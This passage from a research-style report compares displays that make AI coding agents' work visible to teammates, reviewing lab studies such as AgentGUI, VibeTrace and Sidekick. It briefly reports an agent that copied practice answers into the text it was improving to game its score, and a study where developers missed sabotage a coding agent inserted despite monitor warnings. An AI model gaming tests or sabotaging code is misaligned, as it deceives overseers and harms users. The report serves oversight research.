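| Location history | Opt-in | Workspace only | In the session |
| Action history (what) | Default, tool names only | Tasks | In the session |

OpenTelemetry's default fields cover eight of the sixteen entries, some only in outline, and its optional fields cover at least part of the other eight. The standards can therefore record gaze, view and intention, but a team may have to turn that recording on. Reach is harder to capture, because even a full trace lists only the tools an agent can call, not everything its credentials permit. CHAP's record of reach is only as accurate as the permissions someone declares.

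The three questions separate the tools more clearly.

| Tool | Does it record the elements? | Can the task-giver see them? | Does it show them to the whole team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Eight by default, the rest by choice | With access to the monitoring tool | No |
| CHAP | All but view, at least in part | If the application offers it | Only if a developer builds the display |
| Identity directory | Identity, and possibly reach | With access to the directory | Only through another tool |
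| Agent view | It draws on stored sessions | Yes, on one screen | No |

### A complete log is not awareness

A team could switch on every optional field without Tom learning anything more, because he doesn't read traces. Even records designed for collaboration can be better suited to auditing finished work than to following current work. Shahid and colleagues list eight questions that a team using CHAP should be able to answer, such as who delegated a task and whether a person changed the result. None of the questions covers whether an agent is changing a particular file now.

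An automatic display can show only information that some system has captured. If the tool call's arguments were never stored, no redesign of the screen could show the €49. A team can add a missing display later, but may never recover session details that weren't recorded. This is a strong reason to record the facts that a display will need, but not to record everything.

OpenTelemetry also has sound reasons for leaving the content out by default, because the text can be large and sensitive, and different people may need different access to it. One option it suggests is to store the content elsewhere, under separate access rules, and put a reference in the span. The shop's team could use the same principle to share the names of files being edited while keeping Mira's conversation private.

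### Which elements to display

Gutwin and Greenberg's two factors, how closely people interact and how often an element changes, help decide what to show on screen. Tom was editing one of the agent's files, while the other two teammates were working on the search page. The agent acted every two minutes on average but arrived and left only once. The table's recommendations are judgements based on these differences, not test results.

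| Element | Changes from 18:00 to 20:00 | For Tom | For the two on the search page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence and identity | Start and end | Constant | On demand |
| Artifact and location | Seven edits in four files | Constant, for the names of files | None |
| Intention | Five planned steps | Constant for the goal, on demand for the steps | On demand |
| Authorship | With each edit | On demand, beside the changed lines | On demand |
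| Action | 60 actions | On demand | None |
| Gaze | 38 file reads | On demand, during review | None |
| View | Possibly with every action | None | None |
| Reach | None | On demand | On demand |
| The six entries about the past | Throughout | On demand | On demand |

Tom's constant display would need about six updates: the agent's arrival with its goal, the name of each of the four files, and the agent's departure. A live feed of every action would send him ten times as many. Mira works much more closely with the agent whenever she corrects it, so she needs to see its current action constantly and the contents of its context window on demand.

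The two factors give reach too little weight, so the possible damage should count as well. People may need to know an agent's permissions before the work begins, as in the PocketOS case, even if those permissions don't change all evening and nobody needs to watch them. Since 3 November, Claude Code has warned users who schedule a cloud task if the task receives connectors (links to other services) that they didn't ask for. The warning appears while the user can still remove the connectors and doesn't stay on the screen for the rest of the session.

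## Laboratory studies of displays that show an agent's work

Nobody has tested the six updates proposed for Tom, but researchers have tested other displays, first with pairs of people and more recently with people and agents. In a laboratory, they can give people the same task with and without a display and compare people's answers with what really happened.

### The baseline: two people and a miniature

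In *The Effects of Workspace Awareness Support*, Gutwin and Greenberg (1998; journal version 1999) tested a display with 20 pairs from the student community at the University of Calgary. Each pair built pipelines in a shared drawing four times as wide and four times as high as the screen. The partners sat at separate computers and could talk and see each other, but could not see each other's screens.

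Both versions of the program had a miniature of the whole drawing in one corner. The plain version, the overview, marked only the part of the drawing that the user could see, and showed an object's new position only after somebody finished moving it. The radar view also showed the partner's pointer, objects as they moved, and a rectangle around the part the partner could see. In the framework's terms, it added location, view and action, and the pointer gave a clue to gaze.

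The pairs did three tasks. Gutwin and Greenberg explain in a shorter paper, *Effects of Awareness Support on Groupware Usability* (1998), that they modelled these tasks on episodes they had seen in face-to-face work.

- Follow: one person had a map of ten joints to weld, prepared the pipes at each one, and had to bring a partner without a map to the same place.
- Copy: one person built a structure from a picture, while a partner without the picture built an identical one at the other end of the drawing.
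- Direct: one person had a map and talked the partner through adding six pieces. The person giving directions could see only the miniature.

The table shows the averages. The word counts include only words that people used to give directions or, in the Copy task, to identify the next piece.

| Task | Minutes, radar view | Minutes, overview | Words, radar view | Words, overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
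| Follow | 3.21 | 4.58 | 99 | 221 |
| Copy | 3.36 | 3.12 | 129 | 73 |
| Direct | 3.19 | 4.39 | 224 | 281 |

With the radar view, participants finished the Follow and Direct tasks more than a minute faster and talked less than half as much in the Follow task. The other differences were small enough to be due to chance.

In the Follow task, people with the radar view moved their own rectangle on top of their partner's. People with the overview depended on their partner's descriptions, which could be wrong. In one session, the person with the map said the next joint was to the right while moving to the left. The partner searched on the right until the speaker noticed the mistake. With the radar view, the partner could have seen where the speaker had gone. A teammate who has an agent's closing message but not its log also depends on a description that could be wrong.

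The Direct task was faster with the radar view because the person giving directions could see a wrong turn as it began. With the overview, partners sometimes dropped a piece of pipe to show where they were. If they then picked it up and moved on, the overview still showed the old position, so the next instruction could start from the wrong place.

The radar view didn't speed up the Copy task, because pairs with the overview could already identify a piece by dropping it where the partner would see it. Pairs with the radar view could identify a piece by dragging it across the miniature, but more of them described pieces in words, which took longer. One participant switched to showing the pieces after saying, "I keep forgetting that we can both see the same radar view". A display therefore helps only if it adds something people can't easily get another way and they remember to use it.

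When each pair had used only one version, people's ratings of the effort didn't differ significantly between the two versions, even in the tasks where the radar view saved a minute. After trying both, all 38 people who answered preferred the radar view overall. People who have never used such a display may not notice that they work more slowly without it.

The two versions differed only in what they showed about the partner, so Gutwin and Greenberg could attribute the saved time to that information. Most of the experiments with agents compare whole interfaces, which makes it harder to tell which part helped.

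### An agent on the designer's canvas

The agent study closest to this experiment is *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, in which professional designers shared a canvas with an agent in the design program Figma. Ten designers tried an early version on two web design tasks of 15 and 25 minutes, giving instructions by voice. A small character marked where the agent was working, and each shape appeared on the canvas as the agent made it, along with short progress messages.

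This display restored awareness of the agent's presence, location, artifact and action, and the designers inferred its intention by watching objects appear. "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening," one said. All ten reported they could anticipate the agent's next steps, and five noticed before the agent finished that it had misunderstood the task. One designer saw the direction the agent was taking with the top of a page and went to find matching reference images for the next part.

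The result may not apply to code, because a viewer can predict what is coming much better from a button taking shape on a page than from a file read. Mira would probably still need the written plan.

The early version also had a problem with authorship, the reverse of Tom's. The program compared the canvas before and after each step but didn't separate the designer's edits from the agent's, so the agent sometimes undid or misread a designer's change. Designers who had seen this stopped editing while the agent worked and told the interviewers afterwards what they would have liked to do. Seeing what the agent was doing gave designers ideas for joining in, but they could act on those ideas safely only if the system also tracked their edits.

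The researchers then built CLEO, a version that records the designer's actions separately and changes the agent's plan when those actions conflict with it or suggest a new direction. Twelve other designers used it for two tasks of 30 and 40 minutes. In a later interview, they watched recordings of their sessions and explained their actions.

The sessions contained 255 turns, each a complete run of the agent in response to a request. Designers could do several things in a turn, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

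| What the designer did during the agent's run | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched without intervening | 70.20% |
| Turned to other work | 69.41% |
| Worked on the design alongside the agent | 33.73% |
| Gave further instructions or a new task | 26.67% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.06% |

Some designers working alongside the agent finished a part of the job it hadn't reached yet, some copied its half-finished work to develop separately, and others changed one element to show what they wanted. They sometimes stepped in because of what they saw the agent doing. In 10.59% of turns, for example, the designer saw that the agent had misunderstood the request.

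In 29.8% of turns, the designer turned to other work and never looked at the agent's work while it was running. Designers disengaged when their own work mattered more to them than the agent's. Four of them also described leaving a problem alone because they were busy and correcting the agent felt like a burden. These designers had asked for the work themselves, and it was taking place on a canvas they already had open. Tom would have less reason to watch, so a display for him can't depend on long periods of attention.

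The study of CLEO had no comparison version, so it can't show how much of the joint work was due to the visible agent. The researchers also recorded what designers did and what they said about it, but didn't test whether they understood the agent correctly, and a designer could confidently anticipate the agent's next step and be wrong.

### Questions about a session that somebody else supplied

Other researchers have tested understanding directly by giving people a stored session and asking questions with known answers. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, built VibeTrace, which draws a coding session as a branching diagram. An icon shows each action's type, such as reading, searching or writing. Its size shows how long the action took, and failed actions are red. Branches show the work of helper agents, or a new attempt after the user returns to an earlier step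 and gives different instructions.

Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about part of a real session. The questions were about what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong or what had caused a failure. Each person answered five with VibeTrace's diagram and five with the ordinary terminal output of OpenCode, the open-source agent on which VibeTrace runs. They got 95% right with the diagram and 76% right with the terminal output. They took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with the diagram and 99.7 seconds with the terminal output.

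In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) used longer tests but only eight people. AgentGUI shows agents as workers at desks in a cartoon office. Clicking a desk opens a feed of the agent's actions, a timeline of how it spent its time, its files and its terminal output. They compared AgentGUI with the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent that produced the sessions.

These sessions lasted 19 to 40 minutes, and in each one an agent either trained an image-recognition model or improved the instructions for a model answering medical questions. Each participant answered 14 or 15 questions about one session in AgentGUI and the same number about another in the dashboard. Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with 93% accuracy in AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% in the dashboard.

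Zhao and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the difference in time by considering every way of swapping the two interface labels within each person's results, which gives 2⁸, or 256, combinations for eight people. The reported p-value of 0.023 corresponds to six of these combinations producing a difference at least as large as the real one. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the time saved, although eight people from a fairly uniform group can't represent all users. The accuracy result is more fragile because it depends partly on one score of 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84%.

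AgentGUI and the dashboard gave access to the same five kinds of information, including tool calls, files and terminal output, but arranged it differently. For example, the dashboard gave a time for each message, so readers had to work out how long each stage took, while AgentGUI drew the stages on a timeline. With AgentGUI, readers answered questions about how the agent had spent its time 59 seconds faster, and questions about the files the agent had produced 74 seconds faster. This is direct evidence that event history and artifact history can be in a record and still be slow to find without a display designed for them.

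However, the quiz told participants where in the interface to find the relevant information. Zhao and colleagues did this so that unfamiliarity with either tool wouldn't distort the comparison, but it also removed much of what makes a log hard to use. In one session, the agent broke its instructions by copying answers to the practice questions into the text it was supposed to improve. It then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the final test. A guided quiz doesn't test whether a colleague would discover the copying without a question pointing to it.

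*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that came closer to an open search. The tool summarizes the work of a group of agents at three levels: the overall plan and its execution, the actions that served each goal, and the detailed log. Twelve developers diagnosed a faulty system with this tool and with a version that had only the detailed log. With all three levels, they identified more potential errors and reported a lower workload.

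The levels correspond roughly to intention, action and action history. The comparison was a reduced version of the same tool, so the result is easier to attribute to the summaries. But a count of potential errors is a weaker measure than the accuracy scores for VibeTrace and AgentGUI, because a person can raise the count by reporting things that aren't errors.

Yan and colleagues also watched eight experienced users work with VibeTrace on two assigned tasks, and invited them to continue with projects of their own. Judging by cursor movement, six of the eight spent most of their time in the panel with the diagram. Users typically started from the conversation, found the stretch of work they had a question about, and opened the details there, rather than following everything the agent did.

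One user had asked for a web page comparing two interface techniques, but the page never appeared. The diagram showed three failed actions in red. He opened them and found that the first, a limit on web searches, had done no harm. The other two failed because the agent had no tool for writing files and couldn't save its work. He confirmed this by reading the summary at the end of the run. The red marks shortened his search but made the harmless failure as prominent as the two that mattered. He also relied partly on the closing summary, and such summaries leave out most of an agent's actions.

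### Noticing a problem while doing something else

The experiment in *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) more closely resembles Tom's situation at 19:00, when he is busy with his own code and nobody is asking him about the agent. Thirty people worked on arithmetic questions while an agent filled in a spreadsheet for them by operating the program's windows and menus. Sidekick put a small window at the edge of the screen with a one-sentence summary, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour that showed its progress. When people returned to the spreadsheet, Sidekick replayed what the agent had done, with spoken commentary.

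People did better overall with Sidekick than alone or with either of two other versions that gave text updates, one in a chat and one in a window at the edge of the screen. They improved on the spreadsheet task and did no worse on the arithmetic. Chang and colleagues report that people were more aware of the agent's state and stepped in sooner when it made errors. This is better evidence of noticing than a quiz can provide, because participants had to divide their attention and decide for themselves when to look. However, Sidekick combined the coloured window with the spoken replay, so the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of the window.

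The colour adds a judgement of whether the work is going well, which isn't among the framework's elements. To produce it, a second model compares the screen before and after each action and checks whether the action had its intended effect. The window turns yellow after more than three errors in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight, at which point Sidekick pauses the agent.

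This rule suits an agent that is stuck, such as one that keeps clicking a button that doesn't respond. It wouldn't catch a single harmful action, because one error doesn't change the colour. It also wouldn't help Tom, because an agent that successfully rewrites his function hasn't made an error by this definition. To warn him, the display would need to compare the agent's files with his.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce overlap, among other problems, for one person who runs several agents at once. Their tool has a planner that shows which tasks depend on each other, a log of each session, and a dashboard that marks the agents waiting for an answer. In a study with 16 developers, the rate of completed tasks was 63% higher with the tool than without it. With the tool, the developers also supervised an average of one more agent at peak, and reported that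 they tracked the agents with less effort and were more aware of the situation.

They did not report significantly more control or significantly more success in redirecting the agents. Long and colleagues' explanation is that people can be aware of progress without having the detail they need to judge and change the work. For example, a dashboard can show that an agent is testing the payment code but not whether the tests cover refunds. The researchers therefore recommend making it easy to get from the summary back to the code and other evidence.

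A display can also fail when it shows the crucial information. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, although they were responsible for the code and were already looking at it. Even when a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code, and developers said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts.

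### The displays compared

The table lists the main elements each display makes easier to perceive. Assigning the elements required judgement, because most of the researchers didn't use Gutwin and Greenberg's list to evaluate their results.

| Display | Main elements | Who watched | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar view | Location, view, action | 20 pairs doing a task together | Time, words, ratings |
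| CLEO | Presence, location, artifact, action, intention | 12 designers who had given the agent its task | Designers' actions and their explanations |
| VibeTrace | Action history, event history, gaze | 20 people reading extracts from supplied sessions | Accuracy and time |
| AgentGUI | Action history, event history, artifact history | 8 people reading supplied sessions | Accuracy, time, workload |
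| DiLLS | Intention, action, action history | 12 developers diagnosing a faulty system | Errors identified, workload |
| Sidekick | Presence, action, action history | 30 people with an agent helping on a second task | Performance on both tasks |
| ParallelPilot | Presence, action, intention | 16 developers running several agents | Completed tasks, ratings |

The comparisons involving agents had similar results. People found what they needed from a session faster or more reliably with a structured display than with ordinary text or logs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it could be, because in each case the researchers had built the tool they tested and chose what to compare it with. Raw terminal output is a weak comparison for VibeTrace because it gives the reader no overview. A short, well-organised text summary would be a harder test, and the text versions in the Sidekick study are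 closer to that.

The studies had 8 to 30 participants, which is enough to detect a large saving of time but too few to show much about how the benefit varies between people. They were also short, so few participants used a tool for long enough to get bored with it. A coloured window that is new and interesting in a laboratory may be as easy to ignore as any other icon after three months, and false alarms would make that happen sooner.

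The time a display saves in practice also depends on how often people have questions. AgentGUI saved 55 seconds per question, so Mira would save between four and five minutes if she had five questions about a session. A faster way to check whether the agent read the refunds code doesn't help her if she never thinks to check. For that, she would need a display that raises the question, for example by listing related files that the agent didn't open.

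The accuracy scores for VibeTrace and AgentGUI are stronger evidence of awareness than the developers' own ratings for ParallelPilot. But none of the measures in the table tests whether people know an agent's reach or what is in its context window. Reach matters most in the cases where an agent did serious damage, so the elements researchers have tested may not be the ones a team most needs displayed.

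### Outsiders, but not teammates

None of these experiments tested a teammate who was doing related work while somebody else's agent ran. In the studies of CLEO, Sidekick and ParallelPilot, the agent was working for the person watching it. Like Tom, the people who answered questions with VibeTrace and AgentGUI had not started the sessions they read. Their results are encouraging for him at 9:00 the next morning, if he can open the log and knows what he wants to ask. But these participants had no work of their own that the agent could affect, and the researchers had given them the session and told them to examine it.

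The pairs who used the radar view did work at the same time and depend on each other. But they shared one task, could talk, and knew throughout that their partner was there, whereas Tom doesn't know that an agent is at work.

An experiment could reproduce his situation fairly simply. One person in each pair would start an agent, and the other would edit a file that the agent will also change. Half of the people editing would see the agent's name beside that file in their editor. The other half would use the same editor without the name, so the two versions would differ in only one respect, as in the comparison of the radar view and the overview. The researchers would ask no questions until the end, but would record how soon people noticed the overlap, whether they did anything about it, and how much of their own work they finished. Some pairs should also get an agent that stays out of the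 second person's files, to show how often the display interrupts people unnecessarily.
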